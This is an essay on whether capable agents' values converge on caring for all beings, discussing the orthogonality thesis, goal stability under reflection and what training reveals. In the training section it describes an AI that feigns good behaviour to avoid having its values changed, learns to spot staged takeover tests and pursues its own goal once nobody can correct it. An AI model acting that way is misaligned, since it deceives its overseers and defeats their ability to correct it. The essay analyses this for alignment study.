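# Whether optimisation pressure makes an agent's values converge on universal caring

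## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a mind that becomes capable enough, or thinks about its own values for long enough, must end up caring about everyone. One thought experiment illustrates most of the disagreement. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a version of it in the comments on Nate Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. In it, humans are about to arrive among a weaker, very alien species that can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as human ones. Before the landing, the locals argue over whether the humans will murder them all.

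Now suppose the visitor is far more capable than any human and has plenty of time. It learns everything about the species, including its chemistry, its languages, the history of each family, and what happens in the locals' nerves when they are in pain. It can predict what each of them would say when pleading for their lives better than they can themselves. It also has a use for the ground they live on. Must it care what happens to them?

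Some people think the visitor would come to care, because anyone who fully grasped what pain was like would have a reason to spare others from it. Others think it could learn to describe the pain perfectly without becoming any more inclined to prevent it. A third group would first ask where the visitor came from, since a creature that grew up among equals and needed their help may have developed some affection for others.

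An agent has *universal caring* if it gives some terminal weight to the interests of every being that has interests, including those that can offer it nothing in return. An agent qualifies even if it gives every other being only a billionth of the weight it gives itself, but not if it loves its own kind and ignores everyone else. An agent's *caring distribution* is how much say over the future it would give to each being, as distinct from what the agent itself likes. Two agents with universal caring can have different caring distributions.

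### Terminal and instrumental values

A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental value* is something it wants as a means to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man wants to give her penicillin because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. He values the penicillin only as a means to keeping her alive, but he wants her to live for its own sake.

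Yudkowsky then writes the distinction into a simple decision rule. The agent picks the action $A$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(A)=\sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O\mid A)$$

where $U(O)$ is how good the agent rates outcome $O$, and $P(O\mid A)$ is how probable it thinks that outcome is if it takes the action. In the example the sister's survival counts 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the man gives her the drug. Terminal values sit in $U$. Instrumental values have no entry of their own: they fall out of $P$, the agent's beliefs about what leads to what, and they change when those beliefs change.

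The same arithmetic applies to the visitor. Suppose it wants ore and rates outcomes by $U=m+wn$, where $m$ is tonnes of ore, $n$ is the number of locals left alive and $w$ is the terminal weight it puts on each of them. There are a thousand locals, and they know where the seams run. While the visitor needs guides, sparing them yields 90 tonnes and killing them yields 60, so even a visitor with $w=0$ spares them. Once it has learned what they know, sparing them still yields 90 tonnes, but killing them opens up the ground under the villages and yields 100. A visitor with $w=0$ now kills them, and one that cares about them spares them only if $1000w>10$, or $w>0.01$.

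In this toy case, a visitor that cares and one that doesn't behave identically as long as the locals are useful, so good treatment in that period is poor evidence of caring. A visitor with $w=0.001$ meets the definition of universal caring but still kills everyone, so whether agents come to care is a separate problem from whether they care enough.

The ore and the locals are two *components*, or separable parts, of the visitor's values, just as curiosity, affection and a sense of fairness are components of a human's. Human components are much harder to sort into terminal and instrumental. Yudkowsky points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief from the inside, although most people who want to ban guns want to ban them for the sake of something like saving lives.

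### Three kinds of optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score best. It appears in three places in this debate.

Optimisation pressure can act on an agent, as natural selection does on animals. Training applies it to a neural network by adjusting the network's internal numbers towards whatever scores better, and markets apply it to firms by bankrupting some of them. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, by the AI researcher Beren (2026), gives a social example. A group whose members cooperate is far stronger than the same individuals fighting each other, so selection favoured the affection that holds groups together and the anger that leads people to punish cheats.

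An agent may also apply optimisation pressure to the world, by searching through possible plans and carrying out the one it expects to bring about what it wants. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips in existence. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, reduces the maximiser's thinking to two questions: how many paperclips would result from a given policy, and how to find a policy that results in many.

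An agent may also apply the pressure to its own values. *Reflection* is an agent's examination and possible revision of those values, and it can leave them unchanged. In an example on Arbital, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he foresees the murders and judges them by his current values. Reflection can also lead an agent to change its values. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several reasons an agent might edit its own goals. For example, it may want others to be able to check that it will keep its promises, or it may already want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.

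One of these pressures can be strong while another is weak. Plankton, one of Beren's examples, face fierce competition but do not plan or revise anything. At the other extreme, a *singleton* (a single decision-maker with effective control over its whole world) could exert more optimisation pressure on the world than anything before it while facing no competition.

Arguments about universal caring often switch between the pressure that shapes an agent's values and the pressure the agent exerts on its surroundings. One optimistic argument is that evolution made social animals kind, so a stronger optimiser will be kinder still. It starts with pressure on the animals' ancestors and ends with an agent's power over its surroundings, without connecting the two. A pessimistic argument is that a powerful optimiser turns whatever it doesn't value into something it does, so strong optimisation destroys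 kindness. But the effect that a powerful agent that was never kind has on the world doesn't show that optimisation would change the values of a kind one.

An exchange in the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* shows why it matters to specify where optimisation pressure comes from. One participant doubts that kindness would survive "cosmic levels of optimization pressure". Another replies that an agent with any kindness in it will steer towards something recognisably kind when it starts to apply such pressure to itself. This addresses the doubt, because the first participant had the agent's own reflection in mind. They answer that the agent may be content with where its reflection leads while outsiders find it horrifying. But the reply would do very little to answer a worry about training or ruthless competitors, because the kind agent doesn't direct the pressure in those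 cases.

### Two ways of caring about all of reality

The *scope* of a value is the part of reality the value is about. It can be as small as the agent's own inputs. Most mothers' concern for their sons is wider than that, because it is about the son himself. Yudkowsky's essay considers a philosopher who insists that a mother who helps her son only wants to *believe* that he is doing well. If that were true, she would be indifferent between a future in which he flourishes and one in which somebody has deceived her into thinking he does, and most mothers are not. Some machine designs do have the narrow scope. AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an intelligent agent, can only care about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, as Arbital explains. A value about a region, such as a gardener's concern for one garden, is somewhat wider, and the widest values are about everything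 that exists.

"Caring about all of reality" can mean having values whose scope is the whole world, or it can mean concern for every being in that world. The paperclip maximiser's values have whole-world scope, but it has no concern for anyone. In Bostrom's version, it wants as many paperclips as possible in "its future lightcone", roughly the whole region of space and time that its actions could ever affect. It values every atom of the weaker species as material for wire, but gives no weight to what the species *wants*. This need not be due to ignorance. As Arbital stresses, the maximiser could predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about right and wrong, and still go on making paperclips.

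A mind that moves from guarding its reward signal to planning for other galaxies has widened its scope, but it may still have no concern for the beings in those galaxies. In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky says that concern has widened many times in human history, as people met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, and later came to care about them. He would be happy with a galaxy full of weird non-organic minds that appreciated their daily lives in ways humans couldn't follow. But he expects that anyone who really understood what a paperclip maximiser had done with a galaxy would be horrified. He thinks he disagrees with people who would let AIs go their own way mostly about that prediction, and much less about how widely we ought to care. Someone can strongly want universal caring and still doubt that it will arise by itself.

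### How strong a claim?

*Convergence* means that agents with different starting points end up with the same or similar values. People who say that capable minds converge on universal caring, and people who deny it, may have any of these claims in mind, from weakest to strongest:

1. A highly capable agent that cares universally is possible.
2. It is likely, in the sense that the capable agents that actually arise have a good chance of being like that.
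3. Most capable agents become like that, from a wide range of starting points.
4. All of them must.

One example of a universally caring agent is enough to prove that such agents are possible. A paperclip maximiser, if one could exist, would refute the claim that all agents must become universally caring, since a single counterexample is enough, but it wouldn't change how likely agents are to become so. Some humans care about distant strangers and about animals, which is some evidence that universal caring is possible but doesn't show that most agents would develop it.

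A claim about "most" minds must also specify a population, such as all conceivable designs, the designs that engineers would choose to build, or the survivors of a long competition. The claim might hold for one of these groups and fail for the others. Caring machines could be "likely" without any convergence if engineers set out to build them and were good at it, even if other minds had no tendency to become caring.

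### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim in this area, which Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, is that an agent of any intelligence could in principle pursue almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whether or not the ends are reasonable. The word "almost" allows for exceptions such as a very simple mind, which may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

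Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal someone could work towards, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Suppose, for example, that rich aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. If the strong form is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people doing it for the money. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to have a limited understanding of itself so that it never noticed how pointless paperclips are. Impossible goals don't count against either form, since nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once.

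Both forms are about which agents *can* exist, not which ones training or competition will produce. Arbital states explicitly that the thesis leaves open what a human researcher would want to build, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may be very hard to bring about. The thesis also allows for a superintelligence that cares about everyone. If it is true, universal caring is possible and "all must" is false, while "likely" and "most" stay open. Bostrom's remark that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values is an additional claim that needs its own support.

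Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complains that the orthogonality thesis has a true but useless version and a useful but implausible one, and that people who use it may switch between them without noticing. The first version covers whichever goals a powerful mind can have, which makes it a tautology. The second covers all the goals that our present understanding of intelligence fails to exclude, and he thinks it is probably false. In reply, Yudkowsky partly concedes the point for agents that never reflect. He writes that arbitrarily powerful ones may exist in the space of mathematical possibilities, but that it isn't clear most AIs in the long run would be like that. Whatever the goal, showing that a powerful agent could have it doesn't show that real AIs are likely to, so anyone who cites the thesis to predict what a real AI will want needs further support for the prediction.

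### The main positions

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nothing forces a capable mind towards universal caring. Soares writes in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he would be thrilled by AIs that cared about sentience everywhere, however alien, but doesn't think we are on track to get them.

Others think that knowledge and reason themselves lead towards moral values. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the thesis because anyone who accepted it in practice could no longer see education as a way to make people more moral.

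Beren takes the middle view that affection, curiosity and anger at cheats arose because they helped creatures compete and cooperate. Other agents in similar conditions, where they have roughly equal power and deal with each other repeatedly, might then develop something similar, even if they did not develop human values as a whole.

On another view that also starts from selection, selection should favour intelligence and growth, but not necessarily kindness. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that weird minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but denies that we should expect a reflective, self-improving mind to keep a thin goal it happened to pick up in training.

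Christiano makes the more modest claim that AIs may well have some wish, possibly a tiny one, to respect the preferences of existing weak agents. He first called this "kindness", then adopted the word *pseudokindness* after Soares used the term "micro-pseudokind" about humans in a reply to him. One of the locals in his story is counting on pseudokindness, hoping the humans will leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources.

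## The case that nothing forces values towards universal caring

A visitor that wants only ore does not value the locals for their own sake. Anyone who thinks that nothing forces a capable mind towards universal caring has to show that such a visitor could exist, that thinking about its values needn't change them, and that training for good behaviour could still produce something like it. The four arguments for this view rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the other three.

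### Consistency does not fix what an agent values

Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are consistent. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reduced consistency to four axioms about lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
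- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same added chance of C.

An agent that satisfies all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all four. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), on his site Self-Aware Systems, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro applies the theorem to a machine that likes both chess and checkers and has to weigh one against the other. The machine must settle on some weighting to be consistent, but any weighting will do.

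The first argument has two premises: that reason asks nothing of an agent's values beyond this kind of consistency, and that a utility function can satisfy the axioms whatever it measures. The second premise is easy to check. Suppose three machines look after trees on a small planet. One wants a high count on its own camera, another wants trees in one valley, and the last wants trees anywhere. Each can do one of three things:

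| Action | Count on the camera | Trees in the valley | Trees on the planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the camera | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Plant 50 trees in the valley | 150 | 150 | 10,050 |
| Plant 500 trees overseas | 100 | 100 | 10,500 |

The camera machine tampers, the valley machine plants in the valley and the planet machine plants overseas. All three are perfectly consistent. Each gives every lottery a single number, and any two numbers can be compared and put in order, which takes care of completeness and transitivity. For continuity, take the planet machine. A 10% chance of the overseas trees and a 90% chance of tampering is worth $0.1\times10{,}500+0.9\times10{,}000=10{,}050$ to it, exactly as much as planting in the valley. The camera machine has a break-even gamble too, with a 1 in 18 chance of tampering and otherwise the overseas trees. Independence follows from a line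 of algebra. If A and B each come with probability $p$ and otherwise the agent gets C, then

$$EU(pA+(1-p)C)-EU(pB+(1-p)C)=p\,[EU(A)-EU(B)]$$

C cancels, so the preference between A and B survives. Nothing in the proof depends on what the utility function measures.

The kind of agent an engineer builds depends on how they write its utility function. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that wants reward can use the box to get the maximum of 1 at every step. Suppose it expects an average of 0.5 from honest work, and believes with probability $P$ that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $P$ and not using it is worth at most $0.5P+(1-P)$, so the agent uses it if $P$ is greater than two thirds. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world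 instead. He gives the example of his own dogs, which he cares about and is confident are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. An agent designed this way has much less reason to fool itself, but no more reason to care about others.

Bostrom points out that even a superintelligence that cared only about its original planet could have reasons to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could use the extra material to build defences around the planet and computers to work out how best to run it.

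The same proof covers concern for others. Let the visitor's utility be

$$U=m+\sum_i w_i h_i$$

where $m$ is tonnes of ore, $h_i$ is the welfare of being $i$ and $w_i$ is the terminal weight the visitor gives it. The visitor can set every weight to 1, or to 1 for its own kind and 0 for everyone else, or to 0 throughout. It can even make them negative and enjoy the locals' misery. It satisfies the axioms every time. An agent that breaks transitivity may pay a little for each of a series of trades and end up where it started, minus the money. Nobody can do that to the visitor merely because it is callous.

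Critics do better to attack the other premise, that rationality requires only consistency. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. His preferences are consistent, but they seem irrational because nothing about Tuesdays justifies the exception. Critics could say the same of a visitor that cares about its own pain but not the locals'. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that consistency, properly understood, obliges every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others.

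Bostrom replies that Parfit's man may well be irrational but could still be superb at prediction and planning. Whether such a mind counts as "rational" makes little difference to the people it might kill. The reply leaves open whether minds that plan well also tend to notice and drop exceptions like this one, which is an empirical question that a definition of rationality can't settle.

### Planning works for any goal

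In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a callous planner could be built, which is a stronger claim than that the idea of one is consistent. His premise is that finding a plan that leads to a result is a separate task from wanting that result, so the machinery for planning can serve almost any goal.

Like Bostrom, he allows for a few exceptions, such as a goal so unwieldy that the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. He starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run and that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. He imagines giving AIXI, or something like it, a goal G and the task of designing an agent that could run in our world and would serve G as well as possible. The designed agent could exist even though its designer can't, since whether a program would work doesn't depend on who thought of it.

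This isn't quite a proof, because it assumes that the designer would succeed. But Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this has to believe a great deal. For some goal G, they must hold that a being with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to design an efficient agent that wants G, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. Because a society is also a kind of agent, they must even hold that a rich and highly motivated human society couldn't achieve G itself. Armstrong thinks this last claim goes against everything we know about people. If G is "clear the land and ignore whoever lives there", it is hard to disagree with him, since, as he notes, people have organised the logistics of genocides for a salary.

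He extends the argument to machines by analogy with a salaried worker. A worker's instrumental goals can be almost anything an employer will pay for, and changing the task doesn't make the worker less intelligent. A machine could combine both roles, with a capable planner that wants an internal reward and a monitor that gives the reward whenever the machine makes progress towards G. The machine as a whole would then pursue G, even if the monitor were simple.

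For superhuman AI, he imagines an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. An ordinary AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and pick the best one for G, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that such a pair is possible has to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

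Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a shorter version of the argument in *Orthogonality*, on the site of their book *If Anyone Builds It*. Someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family doesn't stop making them just because cubes are boring. If the calculations that tell that person how to make cubes were connected directly to another mind's actions, the second mind would make cubes for no further reason. Like the paperclip maximiser, it could get top marks in a written ethics exam and still go on making them.

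Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, on the site Read the Sequences, that no argument persuades every possible mind, so an agent that makes cubes can't necessarily be talked out of it. If a mind accepts an argument, and accepting it consists in a transistor putting out +3 volts, an engineer could build an almost identical mind in which the transistor puts out −3 volts at that moment. No law of physics prevents this. Yudkowsky thinks people expect the argument to win anyway because they picture a ghost inside the machine that reads the code and overrules whatever it finds unreasonable. But there is no such ghost, and when a mind reviews its own code, it does so by running that code.

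One problem with this argument is that it would prove the same about arithmetic. A possible mind could want not to die, know that a drink is poisoned, and conclude that it should drink it, but it would soon be dead. Among minds that still function after a while, good arguments about facts are close to universally compelling, because a mind that rejects them keeps failing at whatever it attempts. So the existence of odd minds can't show by itself that morality differs from mathematics. A difference in the consequences of getting them wrong would show it. Bad arithmetic hurts the visitor whether it wants ore or the locals' happiness, but giving the locals a weight of zero doesn't make its mining any worse unless somebody can punish it.

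A more serious objection is to the premise that knowledge and values can be separated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation "highly unrealistic" because, in living things, the two evolved together to serve survival and growth, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair description of animals, and AI designs that can't separate the two may well exist, but it doesn't show that values converge on universal caring. If an animal learns whatever helps it survive, its values shape all of its intelligence, and those values can still be entirely selfish. The objection also doesn't answer Armstrong's example of the salaried worker, who evolved like everyone else and can still plan for ends that mean nothing to him.

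### An agent judges a change to its values by the values it has

The third argument is that reflection gives a callous visitor no reason to become caring. Its premises are that the agent foresees what a change to its values would make it do, and that it judges the result by its current values. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder for this reason. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013, also on Self-Aware Systems) gives the example of a chess robot that resists anyone who tries to make it like checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

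The visitor wants only ore, so it values outcomes by $U=m$, where $m$ is the tonnes of ore it gets. If it kills the thousand locals it gets 100 tonnes, and if it spares them it gets 90. Someone offers it a pill that would change its values to $U'=m+n$, where $n$ is the number of locals alive. It foresees that after the pill it would spare them, since $90+1000$ is more than 100. But it judges the offer by $U$, so it declines the pill because it would get ten tonnes less ore.

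Both premises matter. If the visitor judged the offer by the values it would have afterwards, it would compare 1,090 with 100 and take the pill. But it would prefer a different pill that made it rate every possible outcome at a million, and after taking that one it would lose interest in both the ore and the locals. An agent that judges by its future values drifts towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, which brings it no closer to caring. If the visitor didn't foresee the pill's effect on its later behaviour, it would expect 100 tonnes either way and might take the pill for no reason.

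Hibbard proved, under some standard assumptions, that agents able to modify their utility functions won't choose to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse the question formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. Every optimal policy then leaves its values essentially unchanged. Their example of a failure is a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning, but can use a bug in its text interface to reset its utility function to a constant 1. If it evaluates the future using its future utility function, it will prefer to make that change, and will then have no reason to play chess.

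The result applies equally to kind and callous agents. A visitor that already gives each local a weight of 1 will refuse a pill that would make it indifferent to them, for the same reason.

There are exceptions, as an agent may trade its goals away. Omohundro mentions a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated army's machines that give up some of their goals to keep the rest. Bostrom adds that an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever affect a decision. To save memory, an agent might therefore drop its concern for beings it never expects to meet, which would narrow its caring.

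The best objection is that the proofs apply to agents with a precise utility function, but real agents mostly have vague or conflicting values. Bostrom himself says that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they value, and that some people want to make their values more consistent. Somebody who isn't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. If an agent's present values conflict, the rule "judge by your present values" doesn't give a single answer.

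This objection shows that reflection can change an agent's values, but not in which direction. Suppose the visitor winces when it sees a local in pain but feels nothing about locals who are out of view. It may decide that distance shouldn't matter and extend its concern to all of them, or it may decide that the wince is a malfunction that interferes with mining and remove it. Soares uses a similar case, an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, to argue that small differences in how minds resolve their conflicts can lead to very different values. In his human example, someone who loves sneering at the other side has a faint doubt about it, and on reflection that doubt can outweigh the much stronger pleasure. This example turns out well because the person already had the doubt before reflecting.

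Others doubt that every goal would survive reflection equally well. According to Arbital, Paul Christiano assigns significant probability to only some goals being stable in a powerful AI that retrains itself, perhaps only goals about its own sense data, because it can check those. A commenter on Arbital whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul considers 99% confidence in the orthogonality thesis much too high, and thinks that if the thesis fails, it is more likely to rule out human values than the goal of making paperclips. He doesn't say that the thesis is false, but if it did fail in that way, a powerful mind would find universal caring harder to maintain than the thesis implies.

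### Training rewards behaviour that many values would produce

The fourth argument is that training leaves an AI's values open, because developers train a network by rewarding what it does, and agents with quite different terminal values can behave identically for as long as the training lasts.

Imagine an AI that trainers prepare for work in a clinic. It handles 10,000 practice cases, and an overseer gives it a point whenever it treats the patient well. Here are three agents that would get all 10,000 points:

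- One is kind. It puts terminal weight on the patients' welfare, so it treats them well.
- Another wants approval. It treats patients well because the overseer likes that.
- The last wants paperclips. It knows that low marks would lead the trainers to change its values, so it plays along until they stop.

Training changes an agent when different behaviour would have scored better. Here nothing would have, so training leaves the kind agent, the one that wants approval and the one that wants paperclips as they are. Their behaviour differs later. Suppose the clinic makes a mistake that a patient needs to hear about and the overseer would rather not. The kind agent tells the patient, while the one that wants approval keeps quiet. Once nobody can correct any of them, the kind agent carries on as before, the second seeks approval wherever it is easiest to get, and the third starts making paperclips.

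Bayes' rule gives a more exact version. If $V$ is a set of values and $B$ is the behaviour in training, then

$$P(V\mid B)\propto P(B\mid V)\,P(V)$$

Suppose a training method has a 20% chance of leading to kindness, 30% to wanting approval, 10% to playing along and 40% to values that would show up as bad behaviour. (These numbers are invented.) A perfect record of good behaviour eliminates the last group and raises the others to about 33%, 50% and 17%, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged at 2:3:1. Good behaviour is evidence against the openly bad agents, but it can't distinguish between agents that would all have behaved well.

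An obvious response is that the trainers choose the cases. They can include the clinic's mistakes and reward honesty about them, or make the AI believe that nobody is watching. If a system has learned never to lie, even to save someone from a murderer, they can correct that too. On this view, an AI that has learned part of morality tends to learn the rest, as long as people keep supplying examples. An AI might also pick up decent values early on, before it is clever enough to pretend to have them.

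This narrows the range considerably, and it weakens the common claim that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but never its bad preferences, since the trainers are part of its reality. But the trainers can't stage a real takeover, because if an AI does take control of everything, nobody is left to penalise it. They can only imitate one, and a system that behaves well just to pass training has a strong incentive to learn to recognise the imitations. Early decency might also not last, because further training for ability may rebuild the system and store its goals in some other form. Behaviour alone therefore can't narrow the range completely, however many cases the trainers add.

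### Why "not determined" does not mean "random"

Every learning method finds some solutions more easily than others, perhaps because they are simpler, or because they reuse something the network has already learned. $P(V)$ represents the training method's tendency to produce some sets of values rather than others. In the clinic, the marks couldn't separate the three agents, so the odds between them came entirely from $P(V)$. The fourth argument therefore doesn't imply that an AI's values will be a random draw from all possible values, hardly any of them kind, though some people who accept the argument conclude this.

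Yudkowsky notes that if we consider all minds that a trillion bits can specify, any claim about every one of them has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This is a strong reason to expect at least one exception to such a claim. But it doesn't show how often anyone would encounter an exception, because no process that makes minds, including the one that produced humans, picks them evenly from all the possibilities.

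Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write in *Orthogonality* that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They think the preferences that present methods instil easily are complex, weird and unintended. Someone else may think that a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing will find human concerns among the easiest to learn. This is a disagreement about $P(V)$, which the four arguments can't settle.

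### Soares's account of human kindness

Soares draws a reason for pessimism about $P(V)$ from human evolution, the one selection process known to have produced kindness. Our kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because kindness made it easier to form alliances and earn trust. He thinks it a mistake to expect the same result elsewhere, because partly adopting other people's goals is only one way to get those advantages. An agent could instead have a long record of honesty or a mind that others can read, or it could merge completely with its allies.

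And if a mind does take on some of its partners' goals, he argues, evolution or training still has to fill in the details:

- how many of the other's goals it adopts, and how strongly
- how long its patience lasts
- how it protects itself from fakers and from people who would exploit it
- which kinds of cheating it is sensitive to
- what makes it treat someone as a friend when it would otherwise merely tolerate them

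Humans have one particular combination of settings, which depends on our ancestors' lives and brains. Soares thinks that empathy may rely on a shortcut. People seem to understand one another with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might keep its model of humans in an entirely different format from its model of itself, and then predicting a person's pain wouldn't hurt it. Soares claims that a mind with a different design can respond very differently to the same incentives, though he doesn't claim to know that AIs will lack empathy.

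How much Soares's list proves depends on whether the question is about niceness or universal caring. For a mind to have what humans would recognise as niceness, many of the settings have to be right at once, and a mind with four of them right might still be very unpleasant to deal with. Universal caring is a looser requirement in one respect, since any positive weight for each being is enough. A mind with very little patience and a strange idea of cheating could still give every being some weight. It is stricter in another respect, because the mind must give weight even to beings that can offer it nothing, which an alliance doesn't require. Soares's list is therefore better evidence about how well other minds would treat us than about whether they would care at all.

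He and Yudkowsky think some parts of human values are less accidental than others. In *Orthogonality*, two alien birds discuss what other species might be like. The more sceptical bird doubts that other species would share the birds' sense of humour, but she thinks love and friendship could arise in quite a few evolved species. She is less hopeful about machines, because people don't make them the way evolution makes animals.

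### From possible to likely

None of the four arguments shows that caring is impossible, or even rare. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* makes much the same complaint as Geraschenko, that people treat what is possible as likely, and some end up believing that intelligence and motivation are unrelated. It describes a small poll its author ran on what the orthogonality thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are too small to show how common the confusion is, but the wording clearly matters.

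Armstrong is partly to blame for the confusion, because he restates his thesis as the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. This could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that a clever agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. He argues only for the first. His main target is the view that *all* superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Even if that view is false, most of them might still have similar goals, much as most humans do.

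*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* offers several ways this could happen, without claiming that any of them is probable. Perhaps nobody can predict social behaviour well without developing a real sense of social responsibility. The easiest route to a powerful AI might be to copy an evolved brain or repeat something like evolution in software, and the result would then have motives like those of evolved creatures. Or kind machines could be about as easy to make as any others, in which case most AIs would be kind because most developers want them to be. Armstrong's reasoning supports this last possibility. He says that designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to stop their AI from becoming moral, and designers who want a caring AI would work just as hard to stop it from becoming indifferent. If every designer wanted a caring AI and succeeded in making one, every powerful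 AI would care about everyone, even though nothing about intelligence had forced it to.

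## The case that knowledge and reason lead to universal caring

Some people think that intelligence itself would help push an agent towards universal caring. In their view, a visitor that kills a thousand locals for ten extra tonnes of ore has failed to understand something that a cleverer visitor would have understood. Moral realists think this is a truth about right and wrong, while the philosopher David Pearce thinks it is what the locals' pain feels like.

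### Moral truths as discoveries

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true and that nobody's opinion makes them true. A realist can argue for universal caring from four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A mind that is intelligent enough would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. They include impartial concern, so that everyone's interests count, whoever they are.

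If all four are right, every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up caring about everyone, whatever values it started with.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends this argument and supports the claim about discovery by comparing morality to mathematics. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that there are no married bachelors. Nobody can see or touch facts like these, so a mind has to find them by thinking, and the paper argues that it would probably find moral truths the same way. Evolution built human brains for having children, yet people still worked out that it is irrational to ignore a pain because it falls on a Tuesday. An AI trained for some other purpose might make similar discoveries. The paper gives little weight to how easily we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, because we can also imagine a brilliant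 creationist and still expect a very intelligent mind to accept evolution.

The argument for impartial concern relies on Parfit's work on personal identity. A mind that followed Parfit's arguments would supposedly see that the distinction between itself and others is arbitrary, and that it has no more reason to prevent its own pain than anyone else's.

The author puts moral realism at about 85% and the orthogonality thesis at close to 50%. If this argument is the only reason to doubt the thesis, the other three premises together must get about $0.5/0.85\approx 59\%$, or roughly 84% each if they are equally likely given the ones before. The result is sensitive to each of them. Someone who accepts the other figures but gives only a 30% chance that moral knowledge would motivate a machine gets

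$$0.85\times0.84\times0.84\times0.3\approx 18\%$$

The essay also gives a figure of 92.5% for realism, which the author gets by adding half of the remaining 15% on the grounds that nothing matters if realism is false, so we may as well assume it's true. This is at most advice about how to act. It doesn't make realism more probable or affect what a machine would do, so 85% is the figure to use. Even with these numbers, the author sees about an 8% chance that AI ends humanity.

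The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A commenter on the essay compares all possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of beliefs. In this picture, reasoning moves a mind along the strands towards a centre near where it began. Because nothing distinguishes the true centre from the others, a mind that starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it. False beliefs in arithmetic eventually lead to contradictions, but a visitor that gives the locals no weight can satisfy every axiom of consistent choice, so no contradiction would prompt it to look for its mistake.

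The essay's reply is that reasoning does more than make our existing beliefs consistent, and can show us deep truths we hadn't noticed. That may be true, but everyone who has reported such an insight is human, so it's hard to tell whether the insight came from intelligence or from intuitions that humans share.

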